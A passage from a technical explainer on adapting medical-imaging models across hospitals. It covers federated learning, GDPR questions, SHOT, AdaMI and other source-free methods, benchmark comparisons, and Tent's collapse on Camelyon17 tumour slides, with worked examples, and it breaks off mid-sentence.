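Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost and the available technology. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so the reassuring average in the example above would not be enough.

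If hospital A's model is not anonymous, hospital B processes personal data about A's patients when it uses the model. The Board expects B to have checked, in proportion to the risk, that A developed the model lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model, but the regulation still covers the data of B's own patients.

Sharing a model is still much safer for patients than sharing their scans, but the protection is weakest when B has the most freedom to repair the model. Source-free adaptation usually requires the weights, and anyone who has them can examine them for as long as they like. A product that returns only an alert, by contrast, reveals little to an attacker. Developers can reduce the risk by adding random noise during training, but too much noise makes the model less accurate.

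### Federated training, step by step

Hospitals that want a joint model can also use federated learning, which sends the model to the data. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own labelled patients.
3. Each hospital sends back the new weights, or the changes to them, but no records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, giving hospitals with more patients more influence.
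5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

If hospital k has n_k patients and arrives at weights w_k, the average for K hospitals is:

w_new = (n_1·w_1 + n_2·w_2 + … + n_K·w_K) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_K)

A real model has millions of weights, and the coordinator averages each of them in the same way. Here is one weight over two rounds, starting at 0.50, for three invented hospitals:

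| Hospital | Patients | Influence | Weight after local training, round 1 | Weight after local training, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6,000 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Q | 3,000 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| R | 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Joint model | 10,000 | | 0.57 | 0.596 |

In round 1, the joint weight is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. All three hospitals start round 2 with this weight. Training on R's patients gives a weight of 0.90, but R has so few patients that this value has little effect on the joint weight. If R has an unusual scanner, the joint model may work poorly there even though R helped to train it.

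Federated training lets hospitals train a model together without sharing records, but each hospital must still keep its own old cases. The GDPR also still applies, because training on records that stay in the hospital counts as processing. The coordinator sees the hospitals' updates, which can leak data in the way described above. Cryptography can hide the individual updates so that the coordinator sees only their total. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also notes that federated training requires heavy communication between sites and is slow and difficult where few patients have labels.

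### What federations of real hospitals achieved

A 2021 study by Ittai Dayan and colleagues showed that federated training can work across many countries. Twenty institutions jointly trained EXAM, a model that used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory values to predict how much oxygen Covid-19 patients would need. Its average AUROC for outcomes after 24 and 72 hours was above 0.92. Compared with models that each institution had trained alone, EXAM's average AUROC was 16% higher at the institution's own site and 38% higher across the other sites.

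In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues described a model from the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative that outlines glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The model used data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It outlined the surgically targetable part of the tumour 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the whole tumour 23% better.

Both studies compared the federated model with fairly weak baselines. Some of the single-site models in EXAM were trained on little data, and the public model in FeTS was trained on only 231 patients. The gains show how much a hospital can benefit from data on other hospitals' patients, which matters most for a disease as rare as glioblastoma. Neither study could test whether federated training matches training on pooled records, because nobody could pool the records.

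Many federated studies in radiology are simulations, in which researchers split one dataset into pretend hospitals on their own computers. In 2025, however, Markus Bujotzek and colleagues reported on a real federation of six German university hospitals, which trained models to outline diseased areas of the lung. In every comparison, the federated models did better than simpler ways of using the hospitals' data. But all six hospitals belong to the same national radiology network, so the result is weak evidence of how well federated training would work for a small hospital abroad.

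### Hospitals outside the federation

Federated training minimises the average error on the patients of the hospitals that take part. For P, Q and R, it looks for the weights w that make this as small as possible:

0.6 × error_P(w) + 0.3 × error_Q(w) + 0.1 × error_R(w)

The formula does not include a fourth hospital, S. If S's scanner makes images darker than any from P, Q and R, the model is not trained to handle them. It may still do so if the three hospitals are varied enough, but the formula does not guarantee this. Su and colleagues therefore treat preparing a model for unseen hospitals as a separate problem, which they call domain generalisation.

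A model trained without pooling the data can learn the same shortcuts as one trained on pooled data. If each hospital takes one training step per round, using all its patients, the weighted average of their steps equals the step a single computer would take on the combined records. If NIH and Mount Sinai had trained Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector this way, they would have got the same network, with the same drop in performance in Indiana. With several local steps per round, the two methods no longer match exactly, but there is no reason to expect the shortcut to disappear.

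Federated training makes differences between hospitals' data harder to notice, because nobody can look at all the images together. The hospitals could at least exchange counts of ill and healthy patients, which reveal very little about any individual, and use them to rebalance training. They would also need to agree on how to define the illness. If one hospital labels sepsis by SEP-1 and another by Sepsis-3, the coordinator averages two models that have learned to predict different things.

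EXAM's results offer some reassurance to hospitals outside the training group. At the largest such hospital to test the model, it identified 95% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours, with a specificity of 88%. But the researchers knew this only because they had tested it on that hospital's labelled patients, and S would have to test it on its own.

### Training on after the old data are gone

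If hospital A updates its model after deleting the original cases, the model may lose accuracy on patients like those it first learned from, because training no longer measures its errors on them. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

An artificial example with a single weight w shows how this happens. Suppose the error is (w − 1)² on old patients and (w − 4)² on new patients. The original model has w = 1, so it makes no error on the old patients. Training on new patients alone moves w to 4, which removes the error on them but raises the error on the old patients from 0 to 9.

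One remedy is to add a penalty for moving the model's weights away from their old values, which A still has. If A adds (w − 1)² to the error on new patients, training stops at w = 2.5, where the error is 2.25 for both old and new patients. In a model with many weights, A would make the penalty larger for the weights that mattered most for the old patients, and it has to identify those weights before it deletes the records.

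Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *CLMS*, use the old model itself as a substitute for the old patients. Their method adapts a model to unlabelled images from a new hospital in roughly three steps, which they train together:

1. One network converts each new image into an intermediate version, and another converts it back. The restored image has to match the original, which discourages the conversion from destroying anatomy.
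2. The method adjusts the intermediate version until it resembles the old hospital's images in style. It doesn't need those images, because many networks store the average and spread of their internal signals from training, and CLMS matches these figures.
3. A copy of the old model learns from the restored images and from public medical images, but its answers have to stay consistent with those of the original model. This keeps the copy close to what the original had learned.

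Li and colleagues report that the Dice score improved by 10.87% for outlining the prostate on MRI scans and by 17.73% for outlining polyps in the bowel, without forgetting in any of their tasks. The method assumes that anatomy looks much the same everywhere and that the images differ mainly in style. That assumption is reasonable for the prostate, but the method won't help when doctors change the definition of a disease, because staying close to the old model's answers would preserve the ones that had become wrong.

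Li and colleagues could check for forgetting only because they had images of the old kind to test on. A hospital that has deleted all its old cases can test the updated model on current patients, but its staff won't know whether the model still works for a rare disease they haven't seen lately, or for the older scanner at a branch clinic. Keeping a few hundred labelled cases just for testing would help a great deal, and is much easier to justify to patients and regulators than keeping the whole training set.

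## Adapting a model without its training data: the SHOT method and its medical versions

Federated training mainly benefits hospitals that join before the model is trained. Hospital B usually has only hospital A's trained model and its own unlabelled images, so it needs source-free adaptation.

Liang, Hu and Feng introduced SHOT (Source Hypothesis Transfer) in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) and tested it on handwritten digits and pictures of everyday objects. Many later methods, including some for medical images, keep parts of SHOT and replace others.

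### Freezing the classifier

A neural network that makes diagnoses has two parts. The *feature extractor* turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the *classifier*, a small final layer, turns the features into a probability for each diagnosis. SHOT keeps A's classifier unchanged and retrains only the feature extractor.

This classifier learned from the features of A's melanomas and harmless moles. If the extractor learns to give B's melanomas similar features, the old classifier will recognise them.

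B can't compare its features with A's, because it has none of A's images. Liang and colleagues therefore asked what the model's outputs would look like if the adaptation had already worked. Each prediction would be confident, and the predictions would differ from one image to another. SHOT trains the extractor to produce outputs like that:

1. B copies A's model and freezes the classifier.
2. B runs all its unlabelled images through the model and stores the features and probabilities.
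3. From these, B calculates a typical set of features for each class, called its centre, and gives each image the pseudo-label of the nearest centre.
4. B adjusts the extractor, 64 images at a time, to reduce a loss made up of three terms.
5. After each pass through the images, B goes back to step 2. Liang and colleagues made at most 15 passes.

### The three terms of the loss

Suppose B has n images and there are K classes. Let p_ik be the probability that the model gives to class k for image i. The first term measures how uncertain the predictions are:

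L_ent = −(1/n) · Σ_i Σ_k p_ik · ln p_ik

Here Σ means the sum over all images i and classes k, and ln is the natural logarithm. With two classes, an image with probabilities of 50% and 50% contributes 0.69 to the average, one with 90% and 10% contributes 0.33, and one with 99% and 1% contributes 0.06. Reducing this term makes the model more confident, whether or not it is right. Liang and colleagues give a five-class example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a wrong class and 0.3 to the right one. Reducing the term can raise the wrong class's probability to 1.

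A model could also make this term zero by giving every image the same confident answer. The second term, the variety term, discourages that:

L_div = Σ_k m_k · ln m_k

Here m_k is the average probability of class k over all of B's images. The term is 0 if the model assigns every image to the same class with probability 1, and it reaches its lowest value, −ln K, when all classes have the same average probability.

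The third term compares the predictions with the pseudo-labels, where ŷ_i is the pseudo-label of image i:

L_pl = −(1/n) · Σ_i ln p_i,ŷ_i

It is small when the model gives a high probability to each image's pseudo-label. The complete loss is

L = L_ent + L_div + β · L_pl

where β sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Liang and colleagues used 0.3, or 0.1 for the digits.

### Correcting pseudo-labels by the nearest centre

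The simplest pseudo-label is the class with the highest probability, but on unfamiliar images that is often wrong. SHOT uses the centres instead. If g_i stands for the features of image i, the centre of class k is

c_k = (Σ_i p_ik · g_i) / (Σ_i p_ik)

The centre of class k is an average in which an image counts more if the model gives it a higher probability of belonging to that class. SHOT assigns each image to the nearest centre, recalculates the centres from those assignments, and then reassigns the images once.

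This simplified example uses one feature and ordinary distances, whereas SHOT uses many features and compares the angles between feature vectors. Suppose 95 healthy patients have a feature value of 0 and 5 ill patients have a value of 1. On B's images, the model gives each healthy patient a 10% probability of illness and each ill patient only 40%. Choosing the more probable class would label all 100 patients healthy.

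The centre for illness is (5 × 0.4 × 1) / (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4), or about 0.17. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for the healthy centre. Ill patients are at 1, which is closer to 0.17, and healthy patients are at 0, which is closer to 0.03, so all 100 pseudo-labels are now correct. After one more round, the centres are at 1 and 0.

This works because ill and healthy patients form separate groups. A healthy patient with a value of 0.2 would at first get the wrong label, and the nearest centre would not correct it if the extractor mixed the two groups.

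Liang and colleagues measured each term's contribution on two image datasets. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object, and VisDA-C is used to test whether a model trained on computer-generated objects recognises real ones.

| Accuracy | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Confidence term only | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Confidence and variety terms | 70.5% | 80.4% |
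| Both, with ordinary pseudo-labels | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| Both, with nearest-centre pseudo-labels (SHOT) | 71.8% | 82.9% |

The variety term made the biggest difference. On Office-Home, the confidence term alone did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The nearest-centre correction gained 1.5 percentage points over ordinary pseudo-labels on Office-Home and nothing on VisDA-C.

### A clinic where 5 of 100 patients are ill

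The variety term is lowest when all classes are equally common. This does little harm in a collection of 65 kinds of object where none dominates, but in most medical tests, far more people are healthy than ill.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 5 of them ill, and the model classifies everyone correctly with complete confidence. The average probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, so the variety term is

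0.05 · ln 0.05 + 0.95 · ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20

If the model instead calls 50 patients ill, 45 of them wrongly, the term is

0.5 · ln 0.5 + 0.5 · ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The confidence term is zero in both cases. Since training reduces the loss, these two terms together favour the model with 45 false alarms.

The pseudo-label term can counteract this if the pseudo-labels are right. To see how well, we assume the model gives each patient a probability of illness of either 0.99 or 0.01. We avoid 1 and 0 because the penalty for a completely confident mistake would be infinite. With these probabilities, the confidence term is the same in every row below, so we can ignore it.

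| Patients called ill | Variety term | Pseudo-label term × 0.3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (all correct) | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| 20 (15 false alarms) | −0.51 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 50 (45 false alarms) | −0.69 | 0.62 | −0.07 |

The even split now has the highest loss of the three, so the pseudo-labels have prevented the worst outcome. But the model with 15 false alarms has the lowest loss, even though every pseudo-label is correct. With a β of 0.1, the even split would have the lowest loss again. In this example, β has to reach about 0.6 before the correct answer has the lowest loss, and B couldn't work out that value without knowing how many of its patients are ill.

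SHOT may not always invent patients, because training starts from A's model and changes it in small steps, so it may stop long before it reaches the lowest possible loss. But the pseudo-labels can get worse during training, because SHOT recalculates them from the changing features.

SHOT therefore assumes that the classes are about equally common at B. It also assumes that the shift is mainly in how the images look, with no concept shift, so the old classifier still works once the features are corrected.

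### SHOT on tissue slides

Guichemerre, Belharbi and colleagues tested SHOT on models that classify a tissue image and highlight the region behind the decision (*Source-Free Domain Adaptation of Weakly-Supervised Object Localization Models for Histology*, 2024). They took one model trained to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes and adapted it to tell benign from malignant colon tissue. Before adaptation, it classified 75.0% of the 80 test images correctly.

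After SHOT, the figure depended on which version of the model the researchers kept, because training produces a slightly different model after every pass. It was 97.5% for the version that best classified a small set of labelled colon images. For the version that best located the relevant tissue in six images where experts had outlined it, the figure was 60.0%, well below that of the original model.

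Both choices used target labels, which a hospital doing source-free adaptation doesn't have. The hospital would have to pick a version some other way, and the 97.5% does not show how well that would work.

### Replacing the even split with a known proportion

If B knows roughly how common each class is, the variety term can use those proportions instead of an even split. In *Source-free domain adaptation for image segmentation* (2022), Bateson, Kervadec and colleagues in Montreal do this for models that outline organs, and call their method AdaMI. These models classify every pixel, for example as prostate or background, so the relevant proportion is the share of the image that the organ fills.

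AdaMI reduces the uncertainty of each pixel, as SHOT does for each image, and adds this penalty:

KL = Σ_k m_k · ln(m_k / t_k)

Here m_k is the share of the image that the model assigns to class k, and t_k is the share expected from anatomy. The penalty is zero when the two shares are equal for every class. SHOT's variety term is this penalty minus a constant, with t_k = 1/K for every class.

If we set t to the clinic's 5% ill and 95% healthy, this penalty is 0 for the correct predictions and 0.83 for the even split, so training now favours the correct predictions. But if B used hospital A's figure of 20%, the penalty would be 0.09 for correctly calling 5 patients ill and 0 for calling 20 ill. A wrong proportion therefore causes the same problem as the even split, but in a milder form.

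Bateson and colleagues could take their proportions from the clinical literature because organs are much the same size everywhere. (In the group's earlier version, *Source-Relaxed Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation* (2020), an extra network trained on source data had estimated the proportions.) They also used a weak label, a tag on each image slice recording whether the organ appears in it at all. These are the Dice scores:

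| | Spinal discs | Prostate | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | two types of MRI image | two hospitals and scanners | MRI to CT |
| No adaptation | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.388 |
| AdaMI without tags | 0.737 | 0.718 | 0.580 |
| AdaMI with tags | 0.742 | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Trained on labelled target scans | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.892 |
| Scans in the test | 3 | 10 | 4 |

The tags hardly mattered for the spine but provided about half of the gain for the heart. Someone has to look at every slice to supply the tags, although this is far quicker than drawing outlines. AdaMI was also not very sensitive to errors in the expected sizes of the heart structures. Errors of 20% in either direction reduced its score by at most 0.01, and errors of 40% reduced it by at most 0.06.

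It is unclear whether Bateson and colleagues also used labels to choose the final model. In the published paper, they write that they kept the version with the best validation score, which requires labelled target scans. But *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation* (Bateson, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), a preprint with the same Dice scores, reports that they kept the version from the last pass.

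AdaMI relies on the assumption that anatomy stays the same while its appearance changes. Tumours don't fit this assumption, because a tumour can fill a quarter of one scan and be absent from the next. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the proportion needed is the disease prevalence among B's patients, which textbooks don't list.

### Making new images look like the old ones

Other methods change B's images instead of the model, so that a scan from B's machine looks as if it came from A's. The CLMS method in the previous section does this using the signal averages the network stored during training.

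Fourier style mining (FSM), another example, uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The strengths of the waves largely determine brightness, contrast and texture, while their positions largely determine shapes, so a program can change the style and keep most of the anatomy. *Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation based on Curriculum Learning* includes a test of FSM on polyps, small growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. For a model trained on one public collection of colonoscopy images and applied to another, FSM raised the Dice score from 0.645 to 0.687.

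This approach assumes the images differ only in style. But the averages CLMS matches also depend on which patients A had. If 20% of A's images show melanoma and only 2% of B's do, matching the averages could make B's harmless moles look more like melanomas.

### Filtering out doubtful pseudo-labels

A model's own predictions make better training labels if the doubtful ones are removed first. *HEAL* (Shi, Li and Qi, 2025) removes them pixel by pixel, or voxel by voxel in a three-dimensional scan. Its first filter calculates each voxel's uncertainty with SHOT's entropy formula, but with base-2 logarithms, and labels the voxel as background if the result is above 0.2. With two classes, a voxel keeps its tumour label only if the model is at least about 97% sure of it. A second filter also takes the surrounding voxels into account.

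These filters can only delete regions that the model has labelled as tumour, so they can remove false patches but can't restore a tumour that the model missed with high confidence. Using them assumes that most of the model's mistakes are in places where its confidence is low.

A further step in HEAL can add tissue back. A second network generates six source-like images from the filtered outline, and HEAL keeps the one whose edges match the outline best. The original model, which never changes, then outlines that image. For brain tumours, HEAL takes the smallest region from the filtered labels and the others from the generated image.

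On brain MRI, the average Dice score rose from 0.589 to 0.773 when the shift was from ordinary scans to scans with a contrast agent, and from 0.604 to 0.735 between two other types of scan. The polyp results show how much came from the filters:

| Dice score for polyps | Kvasir to CVC | CVC to Kvasir |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.651 | 0.602 |
| First filter | 0.726 | 0.631 |
| Both filters | 0.764 | 0.638 |
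| HEAL with generated images | 0.818 | 0.665 |

Kvasir and CVC are two public collections of colonoscopy images. The filters provided about two-thirds of the gain when adapting from one collection to the other, and just over half in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.2 without giving a reason, so a reader can't tell whether they had tried other values on labelled target images. Hospital A would also have to supply the image generator, because the generator has to learn from source data.

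The curriculum learning method keeps the doubtful images but gives them less weight at first. The model being adapted starts as a copy of the original, rescaled to the new images. The method compares the two models' predictions for each target image. If they agree, the image counts as easy and gets more weight early on. The pseudo-labels also change gradually. At the start, half of the training signal comes from the original model's labels and half from the adapting model's. By the tenth pass, the original model's share is down to about 12%.

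The researchers tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, where doctors compare the optic disc with the cup, the hollow inside it, to look for signs of glaucoma. In one of two new collections, the Dice score rose from 0.832 to 0.919 for the disc and from 0.745 to 0.813 for the cup. On the polyp images used to test FSM, the score rose from 0.645 to 0.698. The method relies on agreement between two closely related models as a sign that they are right, but they may well share a mistake. The researchers chose a constant in the weighting formula "empirically" and describe only training and test images for the target collections, so they may have chosen the constant using the test results.

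### Generating substitutes for the missing images

A model that trains only on B's images and its own pseudo-labels can lose what it learned at A. Generated images can take the place of A's data during retraining. Grossman, Cahan and Greenspan (2026), in *SymmAdapt*, use a single network that works in both directions. Given a scan, it outlines the organs, and given an outline, it generates a scan. It learns both tasks from A's labelled data. Hospital B then proceeds as follows:

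1. The network outlines the organs in each of B's scans.
2. From each outline, it generates a scan in the style of A's images.
3. It outlines the organs in the generated scan. If the two outlines have an average Dice score of at least 0.85, and at least 0.70 for every organ, B keeps the pair.
4. B retrains the network on its real scans together with the generated ones.

Grossman and colleagues adapted a network from MRI to CT scans of the liver, spleen and kidneys. About 84% of the image slices passed the check in step 3.

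| | Dice score on CT |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no adaptation | 0.770 |
| SymmAdapt's network, no adaptation | 0.844 |
| Retrained on real scans only | 0.687 |
| Retrained on real and generated scans, no check | 0.841 |
| Full method | 0.872 |
| Trained on labelled CT scans | 0.924 |

Retraining without the generated scans made the network much worse than leaving it alone. The full method improved on the unadapted network by only 0.028, whereas the choice of network had already gained 0.074. Hospital B can't make that choice, because the network has to be trained on A's data. Grossman and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work with every existing model.

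Looser and stricter checks gave scores within 0.005 of one another. This is some reassurance for a hospital that has no labels for choosing the thresholds, though other settings may matter more.

The method assumes that organs have the same shapes at both hospitals and that the first outlines are roughly right. A high-confidence mistake can pass the check, because the network may generate a scan that fits the wrong outline and then outline that scan the same way. A network that generates realistic scans could also reveal more about A's patients than an ordinary network, so A would have to examine that risk before sending it.

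### Asking a larger model for the labels

The pseudo-labels can also come from a model other than hospital A's. *Tell2Adapt* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets them from BiomedParse, a large model that outlines whatever a short text prompt names, such as "Liver in abdomen CT". A language model first corrects typing errors in the prompts and puts them into a standard form. Hospital A's model then trains on B's images with BiomedParse's outlines as labels, and a final step deletes patches whose brightness is unusual for the organ.

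B could use BiomedParse directly, but it needs about 26 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 5 for the adapted model. The gains were by far the largest of any method here:

| Task | Before | After | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 abdominal organs, MRI to CT | 0.474 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 13 abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 0.643 | 0.823 | 0.862 |
| Main pumping chamber of the heart, MRI to ultrasound | 0.017 | 0.946 | 0.944 |
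| Polyps, Kvasir to CVC | 0.651 | 0.891 | 0.998 |

In the heart example, hospital A's model was practically useless on ultrasound, so almost all the knowledge must have come from BiomedParse. The method is closer to training a small new model without hiring anyone to draw outlines than to repairing the old one. It therefore assumes little about the shift between A and B, but it does assume that the large model already handles the organ and the type of scan well.

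There are two reasons to expect smaller gains in a hospital. The researchers split the data by image slice, not by patient, so neighbouring slices of the same organ could end up in both the training and test sets. And if BiomedParse had trained on labelled images from these public collections, target labels would have entered the experiment indirectly. B would not have that advantage with its own scans, so it should find out what the large model was trained on before relying on such results.

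### What losing the source data costs

*Unified and Semantically Grounded Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the same method with and without source data during adaptation. Its network describes each patient's anatomy as a blend of a few typical shapes, which it then bends to fit the scan. Those shapes stay in the network after the source data are gone. The network scored 0.831 on heart scans and 0.870 on abdominal scans without source data, compared with 0.841 and 0.897 with them.

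An ordinary network can lose more accuracy when the source images are unavailable. In Bateson and colleagues' tests, a method that used source images scored 0.824 on the spine and 0.831 on the prostate, while AdaMI, which worked without them, scored 0.742 and 0.795. Both results suggest that adaptation can recover a good part of the lost accuracy without A's images, at least for organs with predictable shapes.

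A hospital still can't choose a method by comparing published scores. *Source-free unsupervised domain adaptation for cross-modality abdominal multi-organ segmentation* (2021) reports a score of 0.868 for the approach AdaMI uses when the researchers supplied the true organ proportions, which are hard to obtain. Grossman and colleagues list AdaMI at only about 0.60 on abdominal organs.

The scores for DFG, another method that uses a large pretrained model, differ even more. For the spleen, with a shift from MRI to CT, Grossman and colleagues list a published Dice score of 0.773 and got 0.746 when they ran DFG themselves. In the *Tell2Adapt* experiments, DFG scored 0.007 on the same organ and kind of shift. Those experiments used different scans, required segmenting 15 organs instead of four, and were run by researchers presenting a competing method.

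## When adaptation fails: twenty methods compared, and tumour detection across five hospitals

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared twenty adaptation methods in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, giving each the same starting network and the same images so that their scores would be comparable. Their benchmark, MedSeg-TTA, covers seven types of medical image. For each type, they trained a U-Net, a standard network for drawing outlines, on source data, then used each method to adapt it to a different collection without access to the source data.

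Five of the methods change the new images to look like the old ones, as FSM does. Five adjust the network's internal features, and five train the network on its own predictions. The last five use prior knowledge, such as the expected size of an organ, as AdaMI does. These are the Dice scores:

| What the network outlines | Source data | Target data, unadapted | Target data, worst to best method | Methods that helped, of 20 |
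|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.582 to 0.667 | 18 |
| Liver (CT) | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.661 to 0.850 | 20 |
| Back of the eye | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.891 to 0.932 | 16 |
| Thyroid nodules (ultrasound) | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.481 to 0.833 | 19 |
| Glands in bowel tissue (histopathology) | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.739 to 0.871 | 6 |
| Skin lesions | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.791 to 0.926 | 9 |
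| Lungs (X-ray) | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.898 to 0.966 | 18 |

The network's performance fell most on ultrasound images when the data changed, and nearly every method recovered some of that loss. On gland images, 14 of the 20 methods made the network worse.

According to the article's text, all four families beat the unadapted network on average for every type of image, but its table contradicts this. On gland images, the methods that change the images averaged 0.811, while the other three families averaged 0.793, 0.801 and 0.798, all below the unadapted network's 0.803. Two families also fell below the baseline on skin lesions. The 0.801 average excludes SmaRT, the worst method on glands, and including it lowers the average to 0.788.

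Averages can also make a family of methods look more dependable than it is. The five methods that change the images averaged 0.576 on ultrasound, but one of them, FSM, scored 0.833 and the other four averaged 0.511.

The methods did so badly on glands partly because the unadapted network had lost only 0.033 there, which left them little to repair and plenty to damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network had lost only 0.046 on lung X-rays, where 18 methods helped. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor gland results to differences in staining and scanning.

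A method's success on one type of image did not reliably predict its success on another. SmaRT came second on ultrasound, skin lesions and X-rays but last on glands. DG-TTA was the best method for the liver and the worst for thyroid nodules. Only three methods improved the average score on all seven types, and one of them, FSM, still reduced the score for outlining the whole brain tumour from 0.747 to 0.676.

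The gland test was also easier than real use because the researchers discarded image patches in which less than 1% of the area was tissue to be outlined. As a result, no method was tested on patches without any such tissue.

### How Tent changes a model

Many test-time methods build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) based on the observation that confident predictions are more often right. Tent therefore reduces SHOT's confidence term, the entropy H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. It leaves out SHOT's variety term and pseudo-labels.

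Tent adjusts only the *normalisation layers*, which keep the signals inside a network within a standard range. For a signal x, such a layer calculates

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ · x̄ + β

where μ is the signal's average, σ is its standard deviation, γ is a scale and β is a shift. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. For each batch of images, Tent does the following:

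1. It replaces the μ and σ stored from the source data with values from the current batch.
2. The model makes its predictions.
3. Tent calculates how small changes in γ and β would affect the entropy, and changes them to reduce it.
4. The model uses the new γ and β for the next batch.

Wang and colleagues saw that the entropy for a single image can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. To prevent this, they relied on all images in a batch sharing the same γ and β.

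On photographs degraded by noise, blur or fog, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating μ and σ alone. Tent also reduced the error of a model trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%. However, when the model was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Recalculating μ and σ can itself cause errors. Suppose a signal is 0 for normal tissue and 10 for tumours, and half of the source images show tumours. Then μ and σ are both 5, so the normalised signal is −1 for normal tissue and +1 for tumours. Now suppose the hospital sends a batch showing only normal tissue, with a signal of 0 in half the images and 0.2 in the rest. Then μ and σ are both 0.1, so half of the images get −1 and half get +1, the value that tumours had in the source images. A real network has many signals,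 and others may correct the mistake, but μ and σ still depend on which patients are in the batch.

A hospital that needs each patient's result immediately has a batch of one. Joshi, Osuala and colleagues (2025), in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training*, adapted a model for outlining breast tumours to one MRI scan at a time. Tent reduced the Dice score from 0.625 to 0.519 on one collection and from 0.659 to 0.628 on another. A method that only recalculates μ and σ got the same scores, so recalculating them must have caused nearly all of the drop. Joshi and colleagues' own method keeps the source values. It scored 0.681 on the first collection but gained nothing on the second, and each test had only 30 scans.

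### Tumour detection across five hospitals

Tent can also fail when the averages are not the cause. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, using Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. The version they used has 455,954 labelled patches.

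Models often do much worse at tumour detection in a new hospital. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a model that was right for 96.6% of new patches from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but for 78.7% and 67.3% of patches from the other two.

Nielen and colleagues trained each model at one hospital and adapted it to another, which gave 20 pairs of hospitals. They kept a fifth of the target patches out of the adaptation and tested the final model on those. For a model from hospital 2, these are the shares of patches that contained a tumour and that the model called tumour:

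| Adapted to | True share | Before Tent | After Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At hospital 4, Tent brought the share of patches flagged as tumour close to the true share. At hospital 5, the model missed at least 70% of the tumour patches before Tent, even if every patch it flagged was a tumour. After Tent, it called every patch normal. Researchers call this *model collapse*, in which a model gives one answer, or only a few, whatever the input.

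The network in this test normalises each image separately, so an unusual batch could not have distorted μ and σ. The attempt to raise confidence must therefore be the cause.

Tent reduced *balanced accuracy* (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) to about 50%, no better than guessing, for a substantial fraction of the 20 pairs. Yet the average over all pairs rose from 87.4% to 87.9%, so a hospital that saw only the average would have thought Tent slightly helpful.

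### Why more confidence can lead to collapse

In a model trained at hospital 2, the features of tumour and normal patches form two clusters, and the classifier's boundary lies between them. At hospital 5, different staining and scanning shift the features, so many tumour patches fall on the normal side of the boundary. Tent doesn't change the classifier, so the boundary stays where it was.

Tent then makes the model more confident about each patch, whichever side of the boundary it is on. Since all patches share the same scales and shifts, the side with more patches has more influence on the update and can move other patches across the boundary. If it does, its majority is larger at the next update and has more influence.

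We can illustrate this with ten invented patches, five of them tumours. The model calls a patch a tumour if its score z is above 0, and gives it a tumour probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For simplicity, suppose Tent can only add the same amount to every score. Each patch's pull on that amount is then z · p · (1 − p), the rate at which its entropy falls as its score rises. A negative pull means that lowering the score would reduce the entropy.

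| Patches | Score | Combined pull under Tent | Weight in the remedy | Combined pull with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 normal | −2 | −1.05 | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| 4 tumours, missed | −0.5 | −0.47 | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| 1 tumour, detected | +1.5 | +0.22 | 5 | +1.12 |

Under Tent, the pulls add up to −1.30, so all ten scores keep falling. Once they have fallen by 1.5, the model misses the last tumour as well. A real network has thousands of scales and shifts, so the scores of tumour and normal patches can also move apart, as they presumably did at hospital 4.

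The same thing happens with ordinary photographs. Nielen and colleagues tested a model on pictures with artificial fog, only 0.2% of which showed geysers. The model classified 25.5% of the pictures as geysers before entropy minimisation and 99.3% after.

### Giving the smaller group more weight

Nielen and colleagues' remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), multiplies the entropy of each image by

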